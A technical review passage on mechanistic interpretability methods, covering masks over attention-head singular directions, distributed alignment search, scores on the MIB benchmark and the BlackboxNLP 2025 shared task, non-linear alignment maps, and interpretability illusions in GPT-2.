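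The learned mask can remove a direction even when its singular value is large. It almost completely removes one direction in layer 11, although that direction has a singular value of 22 and promotes words such as "her" and "herself". The direction's average activation is 0.76 when the answer is "he" and 0.77 when it is "she", so it can't help to distinguish the two. Ahmad and colleagues say that their masks reach a much lower KL divergence than keeping the largest directions or random ones, but they don't give the figures in any table.

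### Several functions in one head

Head 6 in layer 9, or head 9.6, is one of the "name movers" that earlier work on IOI identified. It attends to a name earlier in the sentence and copies it to the output. Ahmad and colleagues examined the QK directions that the mask kept and describe three functions:

| Direction | Function | Mask entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finds the first token | 0.53 | scores 20 to 25 times as high there as elsewhere |
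| 7 | separates names from actions | 0.64 | averages +3.5 for names and −4.4 for actions |
| 28 | picks out names, especially at first mention | 0.97 | "Kevin" scores 5.2 at first mention and 2.1 at the second |

Another name mover, head 9.9, has a direction that scores the second mention of a name 2.3 points lower than the first. Earlier work had attributed this kind of suppression to a separate group of heads. A whole-head mask would give head 9.9 a single number, so it couldn't show this suppression separately from the head's role as a name mover.

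These results make it plausible that one head does several things. One function of head 9.6, finding the first token, is clearly different from finding names. The other two are harder to separate because both raise the scores of names, and directions at right angles in the weights can still respond to the same words. The researchers inferred the functions from the scores that tokens receive in IOI prompts, without removing each direction to see what the head could no longer do.

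Some of the labels are weakly supported. In head 10.0, a direction said to favour the indirect object gives it the higher score in only 54% to 59% of cases. If the comparison is between the two names, that is barely better than chance. Ahmad and colleagues say this figure mirrors the model's success rate on IOI, but they report that rate as 79%.

### Swapping "he" and "she"

The causal evidence is better for the OV directions, which the researchers did alter. In their pronoun task, the model completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". Each OV direction writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by a strength that depends on the prompt. Multiplying the vector by the model's output matrix shows which words it makes more likely. For example, one direction in head 10.9 makes "she" and "her" more likely, and its average strength is −0.27 in prompts about men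 and +0.65 in prompts about women.

Ahmad and colleagues replaced the strengths of the gendered directions with their averages for the opposite gender. They then repeated the test with the change multiplied by 2, 5 and larger factors.

| Prompts | Multiplier | Logit gap before | Logit gap after | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he" | 1 | 2.5 | −1.1 | 83.5% |
| "he" | 2 | 2.5 | −3.8 | 100% |
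| "she" | 1 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 4.7% |
| "she" | 2 | 2.8 | −1.7 | 67% |
| "she" | 5 | 2.8 | −9.9 | 100% |

The logit gap is the score of the right pronoun minus the score of the wrong one. According to the paper's main text, the interventions flip predictions "with perfect accuracy", but this holds only after amplification. A multiplier of 20 pushes the gap to about −42, far outside the model's normal range. This result mainly confirms that a direction that writes "she" can make the model output "she" if it is strong enough.

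The rows with a multiplier of 1 are more informative about what the model normally does. The selected directions account for much of the preference for "he" but only part of the preference for "she". The rest could come from other heads, from MLPs or from directions the researchers didn't include. They also added the change directly to the final residual stream, so the test doesn't measure any effect these directions have through later layers.

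### When singular directions match features

A mask over singular directions is useful only if the quantities a head uses lie along them. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, study when to expect this. They trained a small model that represents 20 features as directions in a 10-dimensional space. The model's one attention head has to attend from one token to another when the first contains feature A and the second contains feature B. After training, the head's QK matrix had a single large singular value, with A along the corresponding left singular vector and B along the right one.

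They also prove a more general result for a head with one such pair. Let x be the direction of the feature in the attending token, and let Σ be the sum of ffᵀ over the directions f of all features that can occur there. The left singular vector of the trained matrix is then proportional to

Σ⁻¹x

If the features spread equally in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity and the match is exact. Otherwise the singular vector is tilted away from the feature. In two dimensions, with Σ four times as large along the horizontal axis as along the vertical, a feature at 45 degrees gives a singular vector at 76 degrees. A mask that keeps this vector measures a related direction, 31 degrees away from the feature.

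Singular vectors are at right angles to each other, so they can match several features only if those features are nearly at right angles too. In a larger toy model, training arranged 20 pairs of features this way. A real head may have to recognise more features than it has singular vectors. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that each feature is then more likely to be a combination of a few singular vectors than to match one of them.

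Head 9.1 on Greater-Than may be an example. Five of the directions that its mask keeps give their highest score to the last two digits of the starting year in 73% to 100% of prompts. All five have mask entries of 1. They could hold five different facts about the number, or one feature could be spread over five axes. If the feature is a unit vector a, keeping a set S of axes q preserves this fraction of its squared length:

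Σ over S of (qₖ·a)²

If *a* is spread equally over five axes, a mask that keeps four of them preserves 80% of it, and only a mask of rank 5 preserves it fully. A subspace that isn't restricted to these axes would need only rank 1, so fitting one would help to tell the two explanations apart. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to fixed axes and suggest letting the singular directions shift slightly during training.

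### Taking the axes from activations

The other source of axes is the network's activity. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on models including Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers suspected that the model marks each drink as first or second and later uses that mark to look up the answer.

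They recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer and token for 500 stories and computed the singular vectors of these recordings. They then trained a mask over the vectors with desiderata-based component masking (DCM), which learns which parts to exchange so that the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. The intervention exchanges the part of the residual stream that lies in the subspace spanned by the selected vectors.

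The loss rewards a high logit for the predicted answer and penalises the sum of the mask's entries. After training, each entry is rounded to 0 or 1. Each mask needed only 80 training examples, or 20 steps at a batch size of 4, compared with 1,600 steps for each MVS fit. With so few steps and a learning rate of 0.01, an entry usually can't move far, so the selection may depend on the starting values.

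One experiment used a counterfactual story that reversed the order of the characters and introduced new drinks. The right answer was "coffee" in the original story and "tea" in the counterfactual. The researchers exchanged activity at the last token before the answer. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the exchange carried over a finished answer. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The exchanged activity evidently pointed to the first drink mentioned, and the model looked up the first drink in the original story, which was beer.

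An exchange like this could show whether the MVS for logic holds a verdict or an earlier step. Exchanging the full vector had the same effects, so the evidence for the pointer doesn't depend on the mask. The masked exchange also shows that a selected part of the vector is enough to carry the pointer.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) masked principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most around its mean. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes and then give instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1". They trained one mask for objects in the initial list and another for objects put in later. During evaluation they set unselected components to zero, whereas Prakash and colleagues kept those components' values from the original run.

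In CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2-2B, each mask worked about as well for the other kind of object as for its own. The researchers conclude that the model uses the same directions to pass on the position of both kinds of object. Yet when they traced the two circuits through attention heads, the circuits hardly overlapped in two of the four groups of heads. Different nodes can therefore write to a shared subspace, and comparing heads alone would not reveal this.

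The choice of basis may have made the overlap look larger. Tang and colleagues computed the components from prompts without instructions, because this gave better results at lower rank. A direction that varies only when an object is put in a box would hardly appear among those components, so neither mask could select it.

### Weights or activations

A basis from the weights doesn't depend on a sample of prompts, and each of its directions belongs to a specific matrix. If a mask keeps an OV direction of head 10.9, the researcher knows which head it is in, what it reads and what it writes. A direction in the residual stream doesn't come with this information. The drawback is that each matrix has its own basis, so if three heads each write part of a variable, the mask has to keep at least one direction in each head, even if all three write along the same line in the stream.

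A basis built from activations can represent that line with one direction if one of its axes matches the line. It also limits the search to directions found in the recorded activity, which makes it harder to exploit directions the model never uses. But 500 recordings span at most 500 of the 8,192 dimensions in Llama-3-70B's residual stream, and a task variable that hardly changes in the sample will be hard to find. The axes are also ordered by size, which can be as misleading for activations as for weights. In Qwen, one channel held nearly all the variance but was irrelevant to logic in the later layers.

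Both kinds of basis give the researcher a short list of candidate directions, so a search needs little data and sometimes no training. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that splits a token's activation into an attention head's singular directions, estimates how much each contributes to the attention score, and removes the unimportant ones step by step. The method works on a single prompt and requires choosing only an attention threshold.

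## Neuron masks and learned subspaces on one benchmark

A mask can only choose among axes that the researcher supplies. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, also learns the axes. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues uses the same test to compare DAS with masks over neurons and masks over other features of the same activation vectors.

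### How DAS learns a subspace

DAS starts from a causal model, a small algorithm with named variables that might describe what the network does. For adding two-digit numbers, one variable could be the carry C, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. If the answer is below 100, its tens digit is the sum of the two tens digits plus C.

Suppose the base input is 13 + 25, with carry 0 and answer 38, and the source input is 17 + 26, with carry 1 and answer 43. If we copy only the carry from the source into the causal model's run on the base, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and the ones digit stays 8, so the output is 48. If a network holds the carry in a certain subspace, it should also output 48 when we replace the contents of that subspace in the base run with those from the source run. The network can't produce 48 by ignoring the replacement, which would give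 38, or by copying the source's answer, which is 43.

Training repeats these steps on many pairs of inputs:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations h(base) and h(source) at the chosen site.
2. Multiply each by R, a d × d orthogonal matrix, which expresses the same vectors along a rotated set of axes.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector.
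4. Multiply by Rᵀ to return to the original axes, and let the base run continue.
5. Adjust R so that the causal model's output, here 48, becomes more probable.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. If D is the diagonal matrix with ones in its first k places and zeros elsewhere, the exchange is

h(base) → Rᵀ[ (I − D) R h(base) + D R h(source) ]

This is the interchange formula with P = RᵀDR, a projection of rank k. The loss is

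L = −Σ log p(y* | base input, exchange)

where y* is the causal model's output after the same exchange. DAS can also locate several variables together by giving each its own block of coordinates, which it may fill from different source inputs.

The standard score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of new pairs for which the network's top answer is y*. A high IIA means that exchanging the subspace changes the output as the causal model predicts. A low IIA is harder to interpret, because the network may not compute the variable, may compute it at another site, may need more than k dimensions for it, or may hold it in a subspace that gradient descent missed.

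### The same exchange with a mask

Desiderata-based masking (DBM) keeps the original axes and learns D instead:

h(base) → (1 − m) ⊙ h(base) + m ⊙ h(source)

The vector m has one entry per neuron, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Training adjusts m to make y* more probable, then rounds its entries to 0 or 1. The method comes from *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023), in which Davies and colleagues searched for attention heads and MLPs that meet stated requirements (desiderata) for how the output should change. Prakash and colleagues applied the same idea to singular vectors.

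In DAS the researcher sets k, while DBM learns how many neurons to exchange. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns both the rotation and where the block of exchanged coordinates ends, so the researcher doesn't have to choose k.

Who chooses the size affects how the scores compare. A mask that can keep 300 neurons can beat the best subspace of rank 10, because the inequality between masks and subspaces holds only at equal rank.

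### Three tasks and six variables

MIB's causal variable track treats every method as a way to transform a vector into features and select some of them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the track's scores for three tasks on Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B.

The first task is two-digit addition, with the carry as its variable. The second consists of multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt contains the answer. One variable is the position of the right option, and another is the letter the model has to output. Suppose the right option is the fourth in the base prompt, which labels its options A to D, and the second in a source prompt that labels them P to S. Replacing the base prompt's position with the source's should make the model output B, while replacing the letter should make it output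 Q.

The third task uses city facts from RAVEL, with a city's country, continent and language as variables. If the base prompt asks for the continent of Paris and the source city is Tokyo, exchanging the continent should change the answer to "Asia". If the prompt asks for the country instead, the same exchange should leave the answer "France" unchanged.

The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers and sets of counterfactual inputs, with the best layer in parentheses. "SAE" stands for the features of a sparse autoencoder.

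| Variable | Model | DAS | Neuron mask | Principal-component mask | SAE mask | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Continent | Llama | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country | Gemma | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Country | Llama | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
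| Language | Gemma | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| Language | Llama | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Carry | Gemma | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry | Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Answer letter | Gemma | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Answer letter | Llama | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
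| Answer letter | Qwen | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 35 (99) |
| Option position | Gemma | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Option position | Llama | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Option position | Qwen | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 49 (99) |

### Where the rotation helps

Averaged over layers, DAS beats the neuron mask in 13 of the 14 rows, by 4 to 40 points. City facts show most directly why a rotation would help. Exchanging the whole vector brings in every fact about the source city, so it should give the expected answer when the prompt asks about the chosen attribute and a wrong one when it asks about another, which fits the averages of 45% to 53%. A good selection has to change the continent without changing the country. A mask can't do that if both attributes use the same neurons, but a subspace can if the attributes lie along different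 directions.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) made an earlier comparison of this kind on Llama-2-7B, scoring methods both for changing the chosen attribute and for leaving others unchanged. A version of DAS trained to do both did best. MIB's results on newer models are similar, although even DAS reaches only 64% to 67% for countries at its best layer.

In Llama, every method reaches 99% or 100% at some layer for the answer letter, even exchanging the whole vector. By that depth the model has apparently selected a letter and the vector contains little else that matters, so the choice of axes makes no difference. DAS has a higher average because it does well at more layers. The best-layer scores differ much more for the position of the right option, at 91% for DAS and 73% for neurons, which is stronger evidence that the rotation itself helps.

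DAS's average lead on new questions is largest on the multiple-choice task, even though that task has only 110 training examples and DAS has to fit k numbers for every channel of the vector, so overfitting doesn't explain these gains. The test sets have only 50 questions each, so the neuron mask's two-point lead over DAS at Gemma's best layer for the answer letter may come from a single question.

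### Where it does not

DAS clearly fails only on Gemma's carry. There, DAS's best layer scores 35%, the same as the whole vector, while each of the three masks reaches 43% or 44%. Overfitting is unlikely because the training set has 34,400 sums. It is more likely that k was too small or the search stalled, since a subspace of the same rank as the mask could match the mask on the training objective.

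None of the methods locates the carry well. Llama gets 95% of additions right and Gemma 74%, but even in Llama, DAS reaches an IIA of only 65%. These models may not use a single carry variable to add, in which case no choice of axes would help much.

The neuron mask has a higher average score over layers than the mask over sparse-autoencoder features in all 12 rows where both have a score. Mueller and colleagues name one exception, the continent in Gemma, but there the autoencoder mask leads by only one point, and only at the best layer. Both masks receive the same supervision, so the difference comes from the features. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations in general, so it need not give a task variable its own feature.

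Principal components do worse than neurons on average in every row. In four rows they also do worse than the whole vector, although a mask that selected every component would match the whole vector if the components spanned the full space. Either training didn't find that mask, or the components leave out part of the vector. The second explanation is plausible for the multiple-choice task, where the components are computed from the few activations that a hundred or so prompts provide.

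DAS has a higher average score than the whole vector in all 14 rows. This is expected for city facts, but for other variables, we need to explain why part of the vector has more effect than the whole.

### Non-linear maps in the 2025 shared task

MIB has a public leaderboard and private test sets that submitters cannot see. A shared task at the BlackboxNLP 2025 workshop used the same system. Hirlimann and colleagues entered the track for causal variables with two extensions of DAS. The larger one passes the rotated features through a small MLP during training, and the simpler one applies only the tanh function, which maps each number to a value between −1 and 1.

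| Variable | Model | DAS | With tanh | With MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Llama | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country | Llama | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language | Llama | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Carry | Llama | 54 | 53 | – |
| Answer letter | Llama | 94 | – | 95 |
| Option position | Llama | 77 | – | 81 |
| Answer letter | Qwen | 86 | 90 | 89 |
| Option position | Qwen | 78 | 78 | 81 |

Arad and colleagues report significant gains across tasks and models. The gains are large for city facts, at 8 to 12 points, but only zero to four points for multiple-choice questions, and results on the carry are one point worse.

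The non-linearity may not have produced the gains. Arad and colleagues describe the MLP as active only during training. If the exchange that MIB scored used an ordinary rotation, and both methods used the same rank, then DAS could have represented the same subspace but failed to find it. The MLP would then have helped the search, and there would be no more reason to distrust the resulting subspace than any other.

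If the scored exchange was non-linear, it may have located features that aren't in the model. Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear maps can do this, and they ask for more controls before anyone treats the learned features as real variables.

### A flexible map can do the task itself

The objection comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They replace the rotation with an arbitrary invertible map φ, so the exchange becomes

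h(base) → φ⁻¹[ (I − D) φ(h(base)) + D φ(h(source)) ]

If nothing is exchanged, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the network behaves as usual. After an exchange, the vector in the brackets mixes two inputs and usually matches no activation that the network produces on its own. φ⁻¹ can therefore send it anywhere without affecting normal runs, including to an activation that makes the later layers output y*. In that case, the map performs the computation that the causal model describes, and the network only turns the result into a word. A rotation lacks this freedom because it transforms mixed vectors in the same way as all others.

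Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable φ always exists under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- Some activation at each layer leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the causal model can be matched to the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that performs it. The second assumption holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but the researchers argue that in practice language models can produce every word in their vocabulary.

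The proof might be of little practical interest if nobody could learn such a map, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as φ. They first tested them on Geiger and colleagues' task of comparing two pairs of objects, each equal or unequal. With rotations, IIA for the equality of the pairs dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggests that this information is located in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so the conclusion about location depended on the restriction to rotations. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

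The researchers also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights on indirect object identification, using a causal model whose one variable records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Before any training, all the Pythia models aligned perfectly with this causal model under a non-linear map. The two smallest never learned the task, and they aligned less well after training than before it. The largest began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every step, including the start.

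IIA measures only runs with an exchange, so it can be this high even in a network that fails the task. On a normal run, φ cancels out and the network still gives the wrong answer.

### How far the objection reaches

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge a limit to their objection. They prove that a perfect map exists, but the map relies on complete information about the activations and the network, which they call an extreme form of overfitting. The proof does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data. The Pythia results weaken this defence because the researchers measured IIA on held-out pairs. A stricter test would use names that never appear in training, as MIB's private test set for the same task does.

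Their own results also include an algorithm that none of their maps could align. The algorithm copies the first object into a variable, then computes the output from this copy and the other objects. IIA stayed near 50% for single neurons, rotations and non-linear maps. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible network, since the activations do seem to contain the first object. So the claim about any algorithm holds for maps of unlimited power, but a map of ordinary size can still fail, and the failure may be due to the limits of the map as much as to the network.

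The simplest answer is to stay with rotations. In the 410-million-weight model, their IIA rose during training roughly in line with the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end, as a measure of the model's own mechanism should. Rotations are not completely safe, since Geiger and colleagues could use them to steer untrained networks above chance when the hidden layer was wide enough. Relying on rotations also means assuming that networks store information in linear subspaces. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found exceptions, and rotations would miss variables stored in those other ways.

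Another answer is to allow flexible maps but measure how much they add. Researchers who faced the same problem with strong probes tried subtracting what a probe can memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity and measuring how briefly a probe can be described. Sutter and colleagues point out that they never agreed on a rule. One could check the shared task's entries directly by training the same maps on a Llama model with random weights. If the maps still scored well, the gain over DAS would be weak evidence about how Llama works.

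### Scoring circuits from the whole network

MIB has a second track, for circuits, in which a method ranks the connections or nodes of the entire network. The evaluation keeps the highest-ranked part, sets everything else to its activations on a counterfactual input and computes faithfulness, the ratio of logit gaps that Mueller and colleagues define. A method could look better if it were scored only at a favourable circuit size, so MIB measures faithfulness f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, and joins the points into a curve.

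Two areas summarise this curve, where k is now the share of connections kept:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how strongly a circuit favours the right answer, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is how far the circuit's behaviour is from that of the intact model, so zero is best.

Because k is on a linear scale, circuits containing more than half of the network take up half of k's range, while circuits below 1% take up only a hundredth. A method that recovered nothing at 50% and everything at 100% would get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random selection does about this well, with a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 in the shared task's evaluation. The areas are therefore a poor guide to finding the smallest possible circuit.

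To compare nodes with connections, MIB needs a common measure of size. It counts a node as all of its outgoing connections, and a fraction of a node's entries as the same fraction of those connections:

size = Σ (entries of u kept / entries of u)

The sum runs over all connections in the circuit, and u is the node where each one starts. If an MLP block feeds 20 later components, keeping the whole block adds 20 to the sum, keeping a quarter of its entries adds 5, and keeping only its connections to three of the components adds 3.

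Under this rule, every node circuit is also a connection circuit of the same size. The best connection circuit is therefore at least as good as the best node circuit, just as the best subspace at a site is at least as good as the best mask of the same rank. As with subspaces, a search may not find the best connection circuit.

The methods in the next table estimate the effect of replacing an activation as

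(counterfactual activation − original activation) · gradient

and improve the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between the two inputs. One version does this for nodes and the other for connections. The scores are CPR on the private test sets.

| Task | Model | Nodes | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.76 | 1.85 |
| IOI | Qwen | 0.29 | 1.63 |
| IOI | Gemma | 1.52 | 3.20 |
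| IOI | Llama | 0.42 | 2.08 |
| Arithmetic | Llama | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 1.87 | 1.05 |
| Science questions, easy | Gemma | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Science questions, easy | Llama | 0.26 | 1.04 |
| Science questions, hard | Llama | 0.26 | 0.98 |

Connections do better than nodes in eight rows, and nodes do better in two, both of which are on multiple-choice questions. The gap is often wide, and three of the node scores are close to 0.25, the score of a method that recovers nothing until the whole network is restored. If a node helps one later component and harms another, a search over nodes has to keep or remove the whole node, while a search over connections can keep only the helpful connection.

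Some of these scores show how different the two areas are. A CPR of 3.20 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuit's logit gap rises above its empty baseline by more than three times as much as the full model's. The same method has a CMD of 0.04 for Gemma on the same task. The two scores must come from different circuits, because an average faithfulness of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20. Presumably, one selection keeps the connections that most help the right answer, and the other keeps those with the largest effect in either direction.

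The reference value also affects the ranking. Connections chosen with counterfactual activations have a lower CMD than those chosen with mean activations in all 11 combinations of task and model. But the evaluation uses counterfactual activations, which favors methods that rely on them. MIB includes one small network trained to contain a known circuit. In that network, a randomly chosen connection in the circuit outranked a randomly chosen one outside it 78% of the time with mean activations and 73% with counterfactual activations.

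Learned masks do well in this track too. Mueller and colleagues single out UGS, a mask-learning method, for its good results. In the shared task, Mondorf and colleagues learned a mask over connections, starting from the gradient-based ranking. This raised CPR from 1.85 to 2.37 on IOI in GPT-2 small and from 1.63 to 1.71 in Qwen, but left it at 1.16 on multiple-choice questions in Qwen.

### Two scores with the same name

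Arad and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean retention in the circuit track and interchange in the variable track. They score a circuit by a ratio of logit gaps, combined over ten sizes, and a subspace by the percentage of correct answers at a single size.

MIB therefore compares masks with subspaces only at a single site. There, a learned rotation usually beats a selection of neurons, although the ranks may differ. The benchmark never scores a circuit of heads and MLPs from the whole network against a subspace at one layer. We can't tell from a CPR of 0.99 for Llama's arithmetic circuit and an IIA of 65% for its carry subspace which selection describes the model's arithmetic better, because the circuit has to perform the entire calculation and the subspace has to represent only one digit of it.

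## When a learned part has more effect than the whole

In MIB's results, exchanging the subspace that DAS learned worked better on average than exchanging the whole vector, even though the vector includes that subspace. A network with two neurons shows how this can happen.

Neuron 1 tracks a feature that is −1 in the base input and +1 in the source input, but the neuron doesn't affect the output. The output equals the value of neuron 2, which is 0 for every input.

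| Exchanged | State afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| the whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| the direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| the direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The two states differ by (2, 0). An exchange along (1, 1)/√2 adds only the part of this difference along that direction, (1, 1). This sets neuron 2 to 1, a value it never takes without an intervention. An exchange along the orthogonal direction alone adds the remaining part, (1, −1), and sets neuron 2 to −1. Exchanging the whole state adds both parts, and their effects on neuron 2 cancel.

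The direction (1, 1)/√2 was the right answer in the earlier example, where the neurons carried a + b and a − b. In that example, exchanging the whole vector would have changed the output as much as exchanging the direction. Here, exchanging the whole vector changes nothing, so comparing the effects of the two exchanges distinguishes the two cases.

### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe this effect as an interpretability illusion. They call a direction causally disconnected if changing it never affects the output, like neuron 1. A direction is dormant if ordinary inputs barely change the output through it, but unusual values would, like neuron 2. A mixture of the two uses the variation in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one. If the mixture makes an angle α with the disconnected direction,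 the exchange moves the dormant one by

cos α · sin α × (difference along the disconnected direction)

This is largest at 45 degrees, the angle in the example.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI). Earlier work had found heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second. The name movers in layers 9 to 11 read this signal and attend to the other name. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find one direction for the order of the names, first in the residual stream after layer 8 and then among the 3,072 neurons of layer 8's MLP, which doesn't appear to take part in the task. They tested both directions on names and a sentence template that were not in the training set.

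| Exchanged between prompts | Fall in the logit gap | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its component that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its component that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(A fall of more than 100% reverses the sign of the gap.)

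The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 neurons into 768 channels, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on later layers. The component of the learned direction that lies in these dimensions has no effect by itself, but when it is removed, the exchange reduces the logit gap by only 13.5% instead of 46.7%. The order of the names hardly affects the MLP's output along the signal's direction in ordinary runs, but strongly affects it after the exchange.

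Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the trained MLP's output. This lowered the logit gap even more than the direction from the trained MLP did. They conclude that such a direction depends less on what the MLP contains than on where the MLP is in the network. They expect to find such directions in any unused MLP between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it, because the signal also enters the MLP's neurons and the output matrix can write along the signal's direction.

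Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect in factual recall. For each of 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL knows, such as the locations of two landmarks, they trained a direction to make the model give one landmark's location for the other. Exchanging activations along these directions had a strong effect, while exchanging the whole MLP activation had almost none. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected component from the directions. They also prove that any exchange along a direction gives the same MLP output as a rank-1 edit to the MLP's weights. This could explain why other researchers have managed to edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

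They judge the residual-stream direction for name order faithful because most of its effect survives when they remove the component that the name movers can't read. Also, the heads known to write the signal are the only components whose output along this direction depends on name order. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, where the signal from earlier components can't bypass the exchange, and checking more than the final output.

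### Whether "illusion" is the right word

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that learned directions can work this way but see this as a fact about the geometry of activations. Inputs make activations vary along many directions, and there is no reason to expect these to exclude directions that the next layer ignores. Geiger, who introduced DAS with colleagues, co-wrote both the reply and the paper it answers.

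The main technical argument by Wu and colleagues uses a network with the state (x, 0, x) and the output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third neuron carries the signal. They calculate that the component of its axis that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), keeps only 20% of the effect when exchanged alone. The test for illusions would therefore reject even this neuron.

That figure comes from using a vector of length 0.45 where the exchange formula needs a unit vector. At length one, the same component gives the full effect, although the reply claims in a footnote that rescaling would make the shortfall worse. The example still counts against the test because, at length one, the test passes both the third neuron's direction and (1, 1, 0)/√2, which exploits the dormant second neuron. The readable components of these two directions point the same way, so the test can't tell them apart when there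 is a single output. The objection is weaker for an MLP that writes to 768 channels.

Wu and colleagues also argue that DAS found nothing in the MLP, because it flipped only 4.2% of predictions there. In their own run, DAS flipped about 4% of predictions in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They point out that the logit gap can fall by half with no change in behaviour, for example when the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%.

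Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several heads write the signal and several read it, so altering one component rarely flips an answer. One result in the reply by Wu and colleagues supports this. When they trained DAS on single heads in layer 8, it flipped no predictions, even for the two heads that earlier work had identified as writing the signal. Low accuracy at one component is therefore weak evidence that the component is irrelevant.

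The reply is more convincing for factual recall. A direction trained and tested on one pair of facts only has to make the model give the source's answer, and it may not work for any other pair. Makelov and colleagues themselves say the illusion seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. But overfitting can't explain the MLP direction in IOI, because they measured its effect on a new template and new names.

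### The parts sum to the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask more generally when a learned part has more effect than the whole, and how much more. They measure the output by z, the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. Let Δ = h(source) − h(base), and let w be the gradient of z with respect to the activation, taken halfway between these two activations. Moving the activation by a small vector v changes z by approximately w·v.

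An exchange with projection P moves the activation by PΔ. If P₁, …, Pₙ project onto orthogonal subspaces that together fill the space, these movements add up to Δ, so

w·P₁Δ + … + w·PₙΔ = w·Δ

The effects of the parts sum exactly to the effect of patching the whole state if z depends linearly on the activation. Otherwise, the sum is a first-order approximation, which ignores terms involving products of changes. In the opening example, the sum is 1 + (−1) = 0.

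A learned part has more effect than the whole exactly when the remaining parts move the output back. The part need not isolate the task variable more cleanly for this to happen. Tanyel and Ayvaz call a learned effect inflated if it exceeds the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, and call the difference its excess.

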